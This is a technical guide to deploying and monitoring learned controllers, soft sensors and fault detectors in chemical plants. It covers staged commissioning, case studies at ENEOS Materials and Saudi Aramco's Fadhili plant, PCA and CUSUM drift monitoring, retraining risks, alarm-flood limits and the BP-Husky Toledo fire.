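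The learned model could also be compared with a simple rule, and is worth having only if it does better. TotalEnergies improved its model by adding inputs such as the rate of change and the distance from the alarm threshold. Dividing the distance by the rate already gives a rough forecast. If the pressure is 3 bar above the threshold and falling by 0.25 bar a minute, the forecast is an alarm in 12 minutes.

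TotalEnergies stopped one part of the pilot, a model that predicted the level in the coke drums. The model was 75% accurate, but the right time to switch drums also depended on conditions it didn't include. Another model, for scheduling the removal of coke from heater tubes, was also about 75% accurate, and the company considers it promising. The company seems to have judged the models more by how useful their predictions were than by their accuracy.

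### Closed loop on one unit

Only closed-loop control shows how the real plant responds to the learned controller. Engineers can begin during steady production by letting the learned controller shift the PID controller's valve signal by no more than five percentage points, so that the PID loop can correct most mistakes. If that goes well, they can give the learned controller the full range the limiter permits, and later extend its use to product changes and start-ups, with a separate trial for each.

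A few weeks of closed-loop control can reveal oscillation, a sticking valve or a saving that the simulator overestimated. They are unlikely to include rare faults or a change of season. Routine use eventually covers more conditions but may still never include a loss of cooling.

For the example reactor's learned controller, the criteria might look like this:

| Stage | Required before the next stage | Stop rule |
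|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Engineers can explain its proposals in all 38 recorded faults | It proposes less cooling during the recorded loss of cooling |
| Simulator | The simulator reproduces recorded upsets, and the controller handles every case from the hazard review that cooling can still control | The controller causes a trip in any run |
| Hardware in the loop | 299 staged switches to the fallback without a failure | One failed switch |
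| Silent running | Six months, including a start-up, with every large disagreement explained | Live inputs are missing or late in more than 1% of readings |
| Advisory mode | Three months in which no recommendation, accepted or rejected, takes the simulated reactor above 113 °C | An accepted recommendation takes the real reactor above 113 °C |
| Closed loop on one unit | 110 days without a switch to the fallback, including a change of product | The controller causes a demand on the trip, or a switch that engineers can't explain |
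| Routine use | To stay in use: a review after every change to the model or the plant | More than ten switches to the fallback in a year |

After a stop, engineers can return the component to whichever stage reproduces the problem, fix it and restart the count. Each stage should also have an end date, so that a trial that neither passes nor fails doesn't become routine use by default.

### Four years at ENEOS Materials

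ENEOS Materials took a learned controller through most of these stages at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan (owned by the chemical company JSR until 2022). The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains the choice of column. ENEOS looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work, had a clear objective and useful data, and could make a real difference to stability, quality and energy use. It did not want to replace automatic control that already worked well. The column had been difficult to automate because the substances in it boil at similar temperatures, the supply of waste heat varies, and rain or snow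 can suddenly change the air temperature.

The team first built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning in about 30 trials. Engineers then checked the controller's behaviour against past records, including its response to problems, and against live readings. They returned to training when they could not explain an action or the energy saving was unclear. The Japanese ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) probably describes the same project. It records a test on a year of plant data, with the output restricted to a safe range and an operator making each decision.

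For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have made about 17,500 decisions. The company's production technology manager credits this period with reducing the risk and helping operators trust the model. Neither Control Global nor Yokogawa gives the share of recommendations that operators rejected, so it is impossible to estimate how much this filtering improved the results.

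The controller then ran the column on its own for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over manually, and all the product met its specification. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that, to pass, the column had to run entirely under AI control for at least 30 days shortly before a planned maintenance shutdown. The run ended when the shutdown began. Setting both a minimum length and an end date was good practice, but the whole run took place in winter, and 840 hours without a failure cannot establish a low failure rate.

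After the shutdown the trial continued for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model still worked after the plant was modified, but does not describe the modifications. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. In 2026 the company reported that it had used the controller for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, with no problems related to the model.

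Rule-based limits restricted the controller throughout its closed-loop operation. The plant's alarms stayed active, and so did its interlocks, which block unsafe actions or shut equipment down. Operators could also stop the controller and return to ordinary control. The four-year record therefore reflects the combined performance of the controller and its safeguards. A controller that reached its limits every day could have the same clean record as one that never did, so a count of how often this controller reached them would be very useful.

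The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to Yokogawa, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's total steam use, the saving would be 10% of the total. A fairer test would alternate the learned controller week by week with the best conventional controller engineers could design for the same column.

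All these figures come from ENEOS Materials, which operates the plant, and Yokogawa, which sells the algorithm and sponsored Control Global's coverage. They form the longest operating record among these cases, but an independent review of the plant's data would make them much stronger evidence.

### Several controllers at Fadhili

Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant uses the same algorithm in several controllers at once. These controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent, which the plant then heats with steam for reuse. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the controllers took over the unit one section at a time and that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed in place.

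In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and manual interventions became far less frequent. In October 2025, Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way. Neither account gives the number of hours in closed loop or mentions a period when operators entered recommendations by hand, as they did at ENEOS Materials.

Several controllers on one unit can also disturb each other. A controller might pass its trial while operators run the neighbouring section, then behave differently when a second learned controller takes over that section. Three controllers, each either active or replaced by its fallback, can run in eight combinations, and adding them one at a time covers only four. A server failure could put the plant into any of the other four, so engineers should test those on the simulator before all three controllers run together.

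## Monitoring the component in service

Results from testing and commissioning describe the plant as it was at the time. A year later, the example reactor's jacket may have fouled, its thermometers may have drifted and its feed may come from a new supplier. Engineers need to notice when the old results no longer apply, ideally before an error reaches the coolant valve. They can monitor in the order an error would travel, checking first the readings that enter the model, then whether those readings resemble the training data, and finally whether the output turned out to be right.

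### Checking the inputs

The simplest checks run in the PLC before the model runs. A range check rejects values that the process can't produce, such as a reactor temperature of −40 °C, which probably means a wiring fault.

A rate-of-change check rejects temperature readings that change too fast. The reactor heats by at most 2 °C a minute below 120 °C, so a rise of 10 °C between two readings is almost certainly an instrument fault. Above 120 °C this is less certain, because heating accelerates in a runaway reaction. If the software rejected the fast readings and kept supplying the last good one to the learned controller, it could hide a real emergency. The software should therefore hand the valve to the fallback controller after two rejected readings in a row, whatever the cause.

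Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so a value that stays exactly the same is suspicious. Suppose a healthy thermometer is read once a minute and repeats its previous reading one time in five. A check that flags ten identical readings in a row would then raise a false alarm about once in five years per sensor, or 11 times a year across 50 such sensors. That rate is tolerable, but the check takes ten minutes to detect a stuck sensor, and the reactor reaches its trip point 12 minutes after losing cooling.

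Comparing two thermometers quickly reveals a frozen reading after a loss of cooling. The reactor then heats by about 1.5 °C a minute, so a frozen thermometer and a working one differ by more than 2 °C within two minutes. The comparison also detects slow drift. If one thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a week, the difference reaches 2 °C after 20 weeks. The check fails if both thermometers drift together or share a frozen input card, and it can't show which of the two is wrong. A third thermometer or a heat balance can identify the faulty one.

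### Readings unlike the training data

Each reading can pass these checks even though the combination of readings was absent from the training data. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives two standard measures of this:

t = Pᵀx

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = ‖x − Pt‖²

Here x is the list of readings, each given in standard deviations from its normal average. The columns of P are a few patterns in which the readings normally vary together, t measures how strongly each pattern is present, and λ is each pattern's normal variance. Hotelling's T² is large when the readings vary unusually far along these patterns. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures the variation that the patterns don't explain. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) calls it Q and treats it as the indicator of new events that break the correlations in the training data.

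To illustrate the difference between T² and SPE, suppose the reactor's feed rate and coolant flow have a correlation of 0.9, so they normally rise and fall together. If each reading is scaled to a variance of 1, this shared pattern has a variance of 1.9, which leaves 0.1 for everything else. If the readings are also normally distributed, 1% of them exceed a T² of 6.6 and 1% exceed an SPE of 0.66.

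| Feed rate | Coolant flow | T² | SPE | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 0 | Normal operation |
| +3 | +3 | 9.5 | 0 | Usual relationship, but outside the usual range |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | The usual relationship has broken down |

In the second row, operators may simply have raised production, but a learned controller would be extrapolating. In the third row, neither reading is unusual alone, but a partly blocked coolant line would produce this combination of high feed and low coolant flow.

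If the limit for each measure is set so that 1% of normal readings exceed it, a measure read once a minute gives about 14 false flags a day. Engineers can track the daily share of flagged readings instead of responding to each flag. If that share rises from 1% to 5% and stays there, something has probably changed.

PCA assumes straight-line relationships. Kernel methods allow curved ones, but they add settings that engineers have to estimate from limited data. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, warn that treating these settings as exact can make the alarm limits overconfident and the alarms unstable. They calculated a range for each measure instead of a single value. On the Tennessee Eastman simulator, the ranges stayed narrow in normal operation and widened during faults. An engineer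 could at least use them to see when a reading near the limit is ambiguous.

Neither measure can detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the inputs from concept drift, in which the same inputs lead to a different output. For example, a slightly weaker catalyst might leave an extra percentage point of the reactor's contents unreacted while changing the heat released by only about 1%. All 50 readings would look normal, but the soft sensor's estimate would be off by one percentage point.

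### A CUSUM chart for the soft sensor

To find that error, engineers need to measure the true value. Suppose the laboratory tests one sample from the reactor each day, and its results normally differ from the soft sensor's estimates by a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the differences, so that a small error in one direction becomes visible after several days. Each day, engineers calculate

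z = (laboratory result − estimate) / 0.2

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k)

C⁺ grows when the soft sensor underestimates the unreacted material, and C⁻ grows when it overestimates it. The allowance k makes both sums fall back towards zero when the differences are only noise. The chart signals when either sum exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the shift engineers want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The usual threshold for this allowance is h = 5.

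Here are ten days after the soft sensor has begun to read about 0.2 points low:

| Day | Laboratory minus estimate (points) | z | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 6 | −0.04 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

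The chart signals on the tenth day, although no single difference reaches two standard deviations. According to JMP, which makes statistical software, these settings detect a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 samples on average. With no shift, a two-sided chart gives a false signal every 465 samples on average. Each side alone gives one about every 930 samples, by the rule for combining the two sides in SAS's *CUSUMARL Function*. These averages assume independent errors and a correctly estimated standard deviation. If today's error tends to resemble yesterday's, false signals will come more often.

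### What can happen in ten days

For ten days, operators would rely on an estimate that is 0.2 points too low. Each point represents 5 °C of possible heating, so the undetected error amounts to 1 °C. For other shifts, the table uses JMP's figures to compare CUSUM with a simpler chart that signals only when one day's difference exceeds three standard deviations.

| Persistent underestimate | Hidden heating | Days to a CUSUM signal | Days to a signal on the simpler chart |
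|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5 °C | 38 | 155 |
| 0.2 points | 1 °C | 10.4 | 44 |
| 0.4 points | 2 °C | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 points | 3 °C | 2.6 | 2.0 |

These delays seem acceptable for the reactor. The smallest errors take the longest to find, and the chance of losing cooling in any ten-day period is only about 0.3%. If the plant had less margin, the laboratory could test a sample every eight hours. It would then find a 0.2-point shift in about three and a half days, but false signals would come every 155 days.

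The chart gives almost no protection against a two-hour stall like the one in the test data, because the stall would usually end long before the next daily sample. The plant needs a check that runs every minute, such as a comparison with the heat balance.

A learned controller that predicts the next temperature can be checked every minute, but the chart then needs a higher threshold, h. With h = 5, a chart on one-minute readings would give a false signal about every eight hours. By a standard approximation, doubling h to 10 reduces false signals to about one every seven weeks if the errors are independent, but lengthens the average detection time from ten minutes to 20.

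A fault detector is harder to check against later events, because the reactor has only about four recorded faults a year. Engineers can adapt the idea of a proof test by replaying recorded faults once a month through a copy of the live detector, with its current thresholds, to confirm that it still catches the ones it caught at commissioning. This finds software and configuration errors, but it can't show how the detector would respond to a fault on the plant as it is today.

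### Plant fault or outdated model

When a model's predictions stop matching the readings, either the plant has a fault or the model is out of date. The cause determines whether to repair the plant or update the model. Updating the model to match a faulty plant would hide the fault.

Suppose the model predicts that the reactor's coolant valve should be 60% open at 110 °C, and it is 70% open. Several causes would look the same on a chart of the prediction error, but other measurements can separate them:

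| Possible cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The jacket has fouled | U, calculated from the heat balance, has fallen | Clean the jacket and leave the model alone |
| The coolant line is partly blocked | Coolant flow is no higher than it used to be at 60% | Clear the line and leave the model alone |
| The thermometer reads high | A second thermometer gives a lower reading | Recalibrate it and leave the model alone |
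| The cooling water is warmer than in any training data | The inlet temperature is outside the training range and U is unchanged | Narrow the operating envelope or retrain |
| A fresh catalyst releases more heat | Heat removed has risen at the same feed rate since the catalyst change | Confirm that the new state is safe, then retrain |

Two of these causes can occur together. If a jacket fouls during a hot summer, retraining the model for the warm water would also make it treat the fouling as normal. Until engineers have found the cause, it is safer to assume a plant fault, because a missed fault can leave the reactor without enough cooling, while a needless inspection only takes some time.

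*Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses two indices to distinguish faults from changes in operating conditions automatically. The static index measures how far the readings are from the usual operating point, and the dynamic index measures whether they are changing in an unusual way. If both stay in alarm, the method reports a fault. If the dynamic index returns to normal while the static one stays in alarm, it reports a change in operating conditions. However, once the control loop has compensated for a fault such as a partly blocked coolant line, the readings become steady and the method would report the fault as a change in operating conditions.

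Another approach is to wait and see whether the change lasts. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a detector that adds a new pattern to its model of normal operation once it has recorded enough similar sequences. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish a new normal pattern from a temporary anomaly. A fault that lasts for months will also produce many similar sequences, so the detector may learn it as normal. *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) argues that changes are much less clear in real equipment than in artificial data, and asks experts to label them. This is slow, but a maintenance engineer may know what caused a change, such as the replacement of a fan.

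*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) divides the inputs into settings and measurements. The detector adapts when the settings change, because that suggests a new operating mode, but not when only the sensor measurements change. On the reactor, the feed rate and the temperature set point would count as settings. The coolant valve's position should not, even though a controller sets it, because the controller opens the valve in response to fouling. Treating the position as a setting would let the detector adapt to the fault.

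### How retraining can make a fault look normal

Some plants retrain their models automatically at fixed intervals. Suppose the reactor has a detector that raises an alarm when the coolant valve is more than eight percentage points further open than predicted. The jacket begins to foul, and the valve opens by another five points each month.

With a fixed model, the prediction stays at 60%. The difference passes eight points during the second month, which leaves more than six months before the valve is fully open.

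Now suppose that software retrains the model at the end of each month on that month's data. The average valve position in the first month was 62.5%, which becomes the new prediction. By the end of the second month the valve is 70% open, a difference of 7.5 points. The software then retrains the model again, so the difference never exceeds 7.5 points. In the eighth month the valve is fully open, and the detector has not raised an alarm.

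Continuous updating makes this worse. If the prediction is a moving average in which a reading's weight halves every week, it lags the valve by less than two points.

Engineers can detect many slow changes by running an unmodified copy of the commissioned model beside the updated one and investigating when the two differ by more than, say, eight points. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on soft sensors, suggests retraining at regular intervals, when a measure exceeds its threshold for several periods in a row, or when performance becomes worse than a recent baseline by a set percentage. A recent baseline is a weak test for slow changes, so engineers should also measure performance against the original one. An error that grows by 5% a month never exceeds the previous month's by 10%, but after a year it is 80% larger than at the start.

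### Fixed, periodic and continuous updating

The most detailed evidence comes from *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024), which used 162 years of combined data from 45 electric motors on ships. A model predicted the temperature of each motor's windings, and the detector raised an alarm when the windings stayed hotter than predicted. On several ships, maintenance had changed the cooling and lowered the normal temperature, in one example by about seven degrees. An outdated model then predicts temperatures that are too high, so a motor can overheat for longer before the detector reacts, an effect Tveten and Stakkeland call blinding.

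Tveten and Stakkeland compared a model with no updating to two methods that adjust only a constant offset in its predictions. The on-demand method resets the offset after it detects a lasting shift, while the continuous method adjusts it using a moving average. They inserted 1,000 simulated overheating faults into the data and created upward shifts by reversing the real shifts.

| Shift in normal temperature | Updating | False alarms | Missed faults | Median warning before failure |
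|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | None | 4 | 68 | 48 minutes |
| Downward | On demand | 9 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| Downward | Continuous | 4 | 30 | 56 minutes |
| Upward | None | 189 | 58 | 49 minutes |
| Upward | On demand | 10 | 95 | 42 minutes |
| Upward | Continuous | 4 | 95 | 42 minutes |

After a downward shift, updating more than halved missed faults. After an upward shift, it removed nearly all the false alarms but led to more missed faults. The test data covers about 67 motor-years, so 189 false alarms amount to fewer than three per motor a year. Tveten and Stakkeland consider updating highly beneficial, if not essential, and the results support this view for the real shifts, which were all downward. After an upward shift, some plants might prefer three false alarms per motor a year to a higher risk of missing a fault.

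A fixed alarm at 130 °C missed no faults in any test and gave at most one false alarm, but its median warning came only 15 minutes before failure. Tveten and Stakkeland caution that nobody could have set the limit so low without a detailed operating history. Still, a plant can keep a fixed alarm alongside the learned detector, so that if an update to the detector goes wrong, the plant loses only the early warning.

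Both updating methods ignore the most recent readings so that they don't adapt to a fault in progress. The delay before a reading is used should be longer than the longest fault, so this approach works only when the plant's faults are fast. Overheating in a motor takes a few hours, and Tveten and Stakkeland count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. Fouling in the example reactor takes eight months, and a delay longer than that would make updating too slow to be useful.

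Sun and Fink's results also show that continuous updating can help or harm detection. They tested detectors on two rigs, one carrying a mixture of air and water and the other a mixture of air, water and oil. The table gives F1 scores from one of the rigs, where engineers deliberately introduced the faults.

| Fault | No updating | Updating on all readings | Updating driven by settings |
|---|---|---|---|
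| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the leak, updating on all readings was much worse than not updating the model, probably because the method adapted to some of the faulty readings. It was much better for the diverted flow. Basing the updates only on the settings gave the best score on both faults. Some of this improvement may come from a better alarm threshold. For a blocked air line on the other rig, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70, but the AUC stayed at 0.61, so the detector was no better at ranking faulty readings above normal ones.

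Tveten and Stakkeland write that periodic retraining is arguably the most common approach in practice. If the interval is too long, an outdated model stays in use. If the retraining data covers periods before and after a change, the new model's accuracy is unpredictable. Soft sensors also learn from laboratory samples, which can be scarce. With one sample a day, weekly retraining adds only seven new values.

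A case from a 660 MW coal-fired power station shows why a trigger should start an investigation before it starts an update. In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on January data to predict the pressure difference across an air preheater, then applied it to new data in April. Between 7 and 10 April, the daily error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row, which triggered an update on the most recent data.

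The best updated models returned to about the original error of 0.038, but the best method depended on how much data it received. With eight-day batches, retraining every layer gave an error of 0.038. With five-day batches the same method gave 0.067, and retraining only the last layer gave 0.040. (The paper recommends an ensemble for the five-day batches, although its reported error was higher, at 0.056.)

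The cause of the failure is less clear. Since January, the weather and the relationships between the readings had changed, and the averaging interval had gone from ten minutes to eight. Ash building up in the preheater would also change the pressure difference across it, and Ashraf and colleagues report no inspection to rule this out. They tested the updated models only on the rest of April. They warn that retraining can make a network less accurate under older conditions, so the plant would need to test the new model on January data before the next winter.

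*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes a more cautious method for soft sensors. A language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and some process signals, and applies a limited correction to the soft sensor's estimate. If the records are unclear or conflict with the signals, the method reduces the correction or returns to the original model. The validated model stays unchanged, so the correction is easy to remove. However, a wrong log entry could still lead to a wrong correction.

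For the reactor, the soft sensor is the best candidate for automatic correction, because laboratory samples provide an independent measurement of the true value. The software could adjust the sensor's offset by up to 0.3 points. Engineers should run the CUSUM chart on the uncorrected estimate, because the adjustments would otherwise hide any drift. Engineers should approve every update to the fault detector, because it has no comparable independent measurement. They should also approve every update to the learned controller, because an update changes how it moves the valve.

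### Warning, restricting and switching out

CISA advises plants to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. A single threshold would be too crude for the reactor, because slight drift in a soft sensor doesn't justify stopping the learned controller, and every switch to the fallback carries some risk.

A warning goes to the engineers while the component keeps running. A restriction limits what the component can do. For example, the soft sensor could stay on the operators' screen but stop feeding the temperature loop, or the learned controller could go back to shifting the PID signal by no more than five points. Switching out removes the component from use until engineers know what went wrong.

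Whether a response is automatic should depend on how much time there is to act. If a thermometer's reading freezes, harm can follow within minutes, so the PLC has to switch out the learned controller without waiting for a person. Staff can leave a CUSUM signal until the morning. Warnings also need a deadline, because people get used to a light that is always on. If nobody has explained a warning within a week, it could become a restriction on the component's use.

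### What to log

After an upset, engineers need to reconstruct what the component received and what it did. CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. For the reactor, each minute's record should contain:

- the raw inputs, before any filtering, and the result of each input check
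- T², SPE and the uncorrected and corrected soft-sensor estimates
- the valve position that the learned controller proposed, and the position that the limiter passed on
- the version of the model, its thresholds and its scaling values
- which controller was in charge, and any action by an operator

The log needs to record when each laboratory sample was taken as well as when its result was reported. The whole log takes roughly 300 megabytes a year at about 70 numbers a minute, so a plant has little reason to delete it.

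### Changing a model under management of change

Management of change is a plant's formal procedure for reviewing and approving any alteration beforehand. Plants usually exempt like-for-like replacements, such as swapping a worn thermometer for a new one of the same type. That exemption can be unsafe for a learned component. If the old thermometer read 1 °C low throughout the training period, an accurate new one raises the model's temperature input by 1 °C.

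Changes that should trigger a review include:

- **Plant:** a new catalyst, a cleaned jacket, a different valve, a new product or feed supplier, or retuned PID settings
- **Sensors:** replacement, recalibration, relocation, or a change to filtering or averaging
- **Model:** retraining, a new threshold, a different input or an updated software library

The review can be short. After cleaning the jacket, engineers might only need to confirm that T² and SPE are still normal and watch the controller's predictions for a day.

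CISA also recommends continuously refining models with new plant data. On the reactor, each refinement produces a new model, and engineers can test it as follows:

1. Record which data the new model was trained on, and search that data for faults.
2. Rerun the scorecard by condition, including start-ups and seasons that the new data doesn't cover. If the new model misses a fault that the old one caught, reject it or explain why.
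3. Run both models silently on live data for two weeks and examine every large disagreement.
4. Install the new model after approval, and keep the old one running in the background for a month.
5. Return to the old model if the new one exceeds an agreed limit, such as two unexplained switches to the fallback.

CISA advises plants to maintain a known good state and restore from a backup when needed. The backup has to include the scaling values and thresholds as well as the model. If engineers restore an old model but leave the new scaling in place, the old model receives inputs in the wrong units. Engineers should rehearse the rollback, and they also have to consider why they retrained the model. If they retrained because of a new catalyst, the old model may be as wrong as the new one, and the plant should use the fallback controller instead.

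### A monitoring plan for the example reactor

The thresholds below are starting points, which engineers would adjust after silent running.

| Check | How often | Warn engineers | Restrict | Switch out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate of change | Every minute | One rejected reading | Soft sensor stops feeding the temperature loop after two rejected readings from one of its inputs | Learned controller, after two rejected readings in a row from its thermometer |
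| Frozen values | Every minute | Ten identical readings from any sensor | Soft sensor stops feeding the temperature loop if it uses that sensor | Learned controller, if it uses that sensor |
| Agreement between two thermometers | Every minute | Difference above 1 °C for a day | None | Learned controller, if the difference exceeds 2 °C for two readings |
| T² | Every minute | More than 5% of a day's readings above the limit | Controller may shift the PID signal by only five points after 30 minutes above the limit | Learned controller, if the plant leaves the operating envelope |
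| SPE | Every minute | More than 5% of a day's readings above the limit | The same restriction after five minutes above the limit | Learned controller, if a second check also indicates a plant fault |
| Soft sensor against laboratory samples | Daily | CUSUM above 4 | Display only, if CUSUM exceeds 5 | Soft sensor, if two samples in a row show an underestimate above 0.6 points |
| Soft sensor against heat balance | Every minute | Difference above 1 point | Operators stop using the soft sensor to set the feed above 2 points | Soft sensor, above 3 points; operators check for a stalled reaction |
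| Controller's predicted temperature against the next reading | Every minute | CUSUM above 10 | Five-point limit after a second signal in a week | Learned controller, if a reading is more than 2 °C above the prediction |
| Fault detector on replayed faults | Monthly | False alarms above the alarm budget for a week | No claimed risk reduction if it misses a fault that it caught at commissioning | Fault detector, if it misses the recorded loss of cooling |
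| Unmodified copy against updated model | Daily | Valve predictions differ by more than 5 points | No further updates above 8 points | Updated model, if engineers find that it has absorbed a fault |
| Switches to the fallback | After each switch | Every switch | Advisory mode after two unexplained switches in a month | Learned controller, after more than ten in a year |

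## Preparing operators to judge alarms and take over

Many of the checks in the reactor's monitoring plan end by alerting an operator. If the plant's risk calculation relies on the operator's response, engineers have to show that the operator would have time to respond even under unfavorable conditions.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), better known as EEMUA 191, and from ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation. According to ABB, a maker of control systems, EEMUA 191 recommends an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes (144 a day) in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another maker, lists a looser target of 288 a day and calls for action above 432.

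An alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, treats the flood as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days.

Many plants have far exceeded these rates. The Energy Institute (2011) gave averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* reports that alarms at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery, fell from more than two million a month, or about 46 a minute across the site, to fewer than 50,000. Engineers used Emerson's software to find the alarms that sounded most often or never cleared, then changed those alarms' limits and priorities.

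The figures come from Emerson, which also says the refinery now meets EEMUA's recommendations. Fifty thousand alarms a month is about 12 every ten minutes, so that claim holds only if the refinery divides them among about 12 operator positions. Oil & Gas Journal doesn't give the number of positions. Before the project, the refinery kept only four or five days of alarm records, too few to calculate ISA's 30-day measure. A plant in that state should fix its existing alarms before it adds a learned detector.

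### One detector's share of the load

Suppose one operator looks after ten units like the example reactor, each with its own fault detector, and the plant lets the detectors together use 10% of the recommended load. Each detector may then raise

144 × 0.10 / 10 = 1.44 alarms a day, or 1% of the operator's load

At one reading a minute, the 0.1% false-positive rate that the reactor's detector achieved in testing would produce about 1.4 false alarms a day, and nearly all its alarms would be false. A detector that flagged 5% of normal readings would raise 72 alarms a day, which alone would take up half the operator's alarm load.

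During start-ups, the reactor's detector raised about two false alarms every ten minutes, which is higher than its daily average and twice the recommended rate for all alarms together. It also missed the only stuck sensor in those start-ups, so the plant would lose little by silencing the detector during start-up until engineers have improved it. In an upset, a detector that repeated its alarm every minute could use up the whole allowance of ten alarms. It should sound once per event and then stay quiet for, say, half an hour.

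EEMUA's alarm rates don't account for the work each alarm causes. A low-flow alarm directs the operator to the coolant line, but a warning that the readings look unusual could concern any of 50 sensors. If each warning takes ten minutes to investigate, the ten detectors occupy the operator for 144 minutes a day. Showing which readings contributed most to the warning would help the operator investigate it. Warnings about slow changes, such as wear in a pump, don't need an operator's immediate action and can go to the maintenance team.

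### Toledo: 3,712 alarms in 12 hours

On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a light flammable liquid, got into the fuel gas system at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The release and fire killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one control desk in the 12 hours before the fire. The desk had been in alarm flood, meaning alarms were arriving faster than an operator can effectively manage, since about 7 a.m., except for two ten-minute periods.

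That evening, liquid was filling a drum meant for gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and a control-room operator radioed the operators outside at 6:17. The desk received 55 alarms in that time, about one every nine seconds. The refinery had counted the operator's response to the high-level alarm as a safeguard, and the screen showed the alarm in the colour for high priority.

The naphtha was coming through a valve that an operator had opened at 5:41 to relieve a different vessel. The most frequent alarm of the last hour, for high flow into the drum, pointed to this source. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until 7:04, nearly 20 minutes after the fire started. Six repeating alarms accounted for almost half of the 765 that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45.

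The refinery's monthly figures gave little warning, because most months of 2022 were within ISA-18.2's targets. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the target even if all the flooding happens in one shift. CSB therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for single floods. EEMUA's guidance describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as hard to cope with, and says that above 100 operators will very likely stop using the alarm system. Toledo's night shift received between 24 and 281. According to CSB, the refinery has since adopted this guidance and now analyses floods daily.

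A learned detector that flagged the drum at 6:00 would have added one alarm to a list that was growing by at least 48 every ten minutes. It would have been useful only with its own display or with software that suppressed the repeating alarms.

### A time budget for taking over

To take over, an operator has to notice the warning, diagnose the cause, decide what to do and act. Then the plant needs time to respond. The table gives illustrative times in minutes for a loss of cooling on the example reactor. The seven minutes for noticing a warning during an alarm flood match the delay before the radio call at Toledo.

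| Step | Quiet shift | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raises a warning | 4 | 4 |
| Notice | 1 | 7 |
| Diagnose | 2 | 5 |
| Decide | 1 | 2 |
| Act (start the spare coolant pump and stop the feed) | 1 | 2 |
| Wait for the reactor to stop heating | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 22 |

On a quiet shift, the operator finishes one minute before the reactor reaches its trip point at 12 minutes. In an alarm flood, the operator needs 22 minutes, so the trip acts first. If the trip failed, the operator would be too late to prevent the runaway at 20 minutes. The response would probably take longer than 22 minutes, because a hotter reactor takes longer to bring under control.

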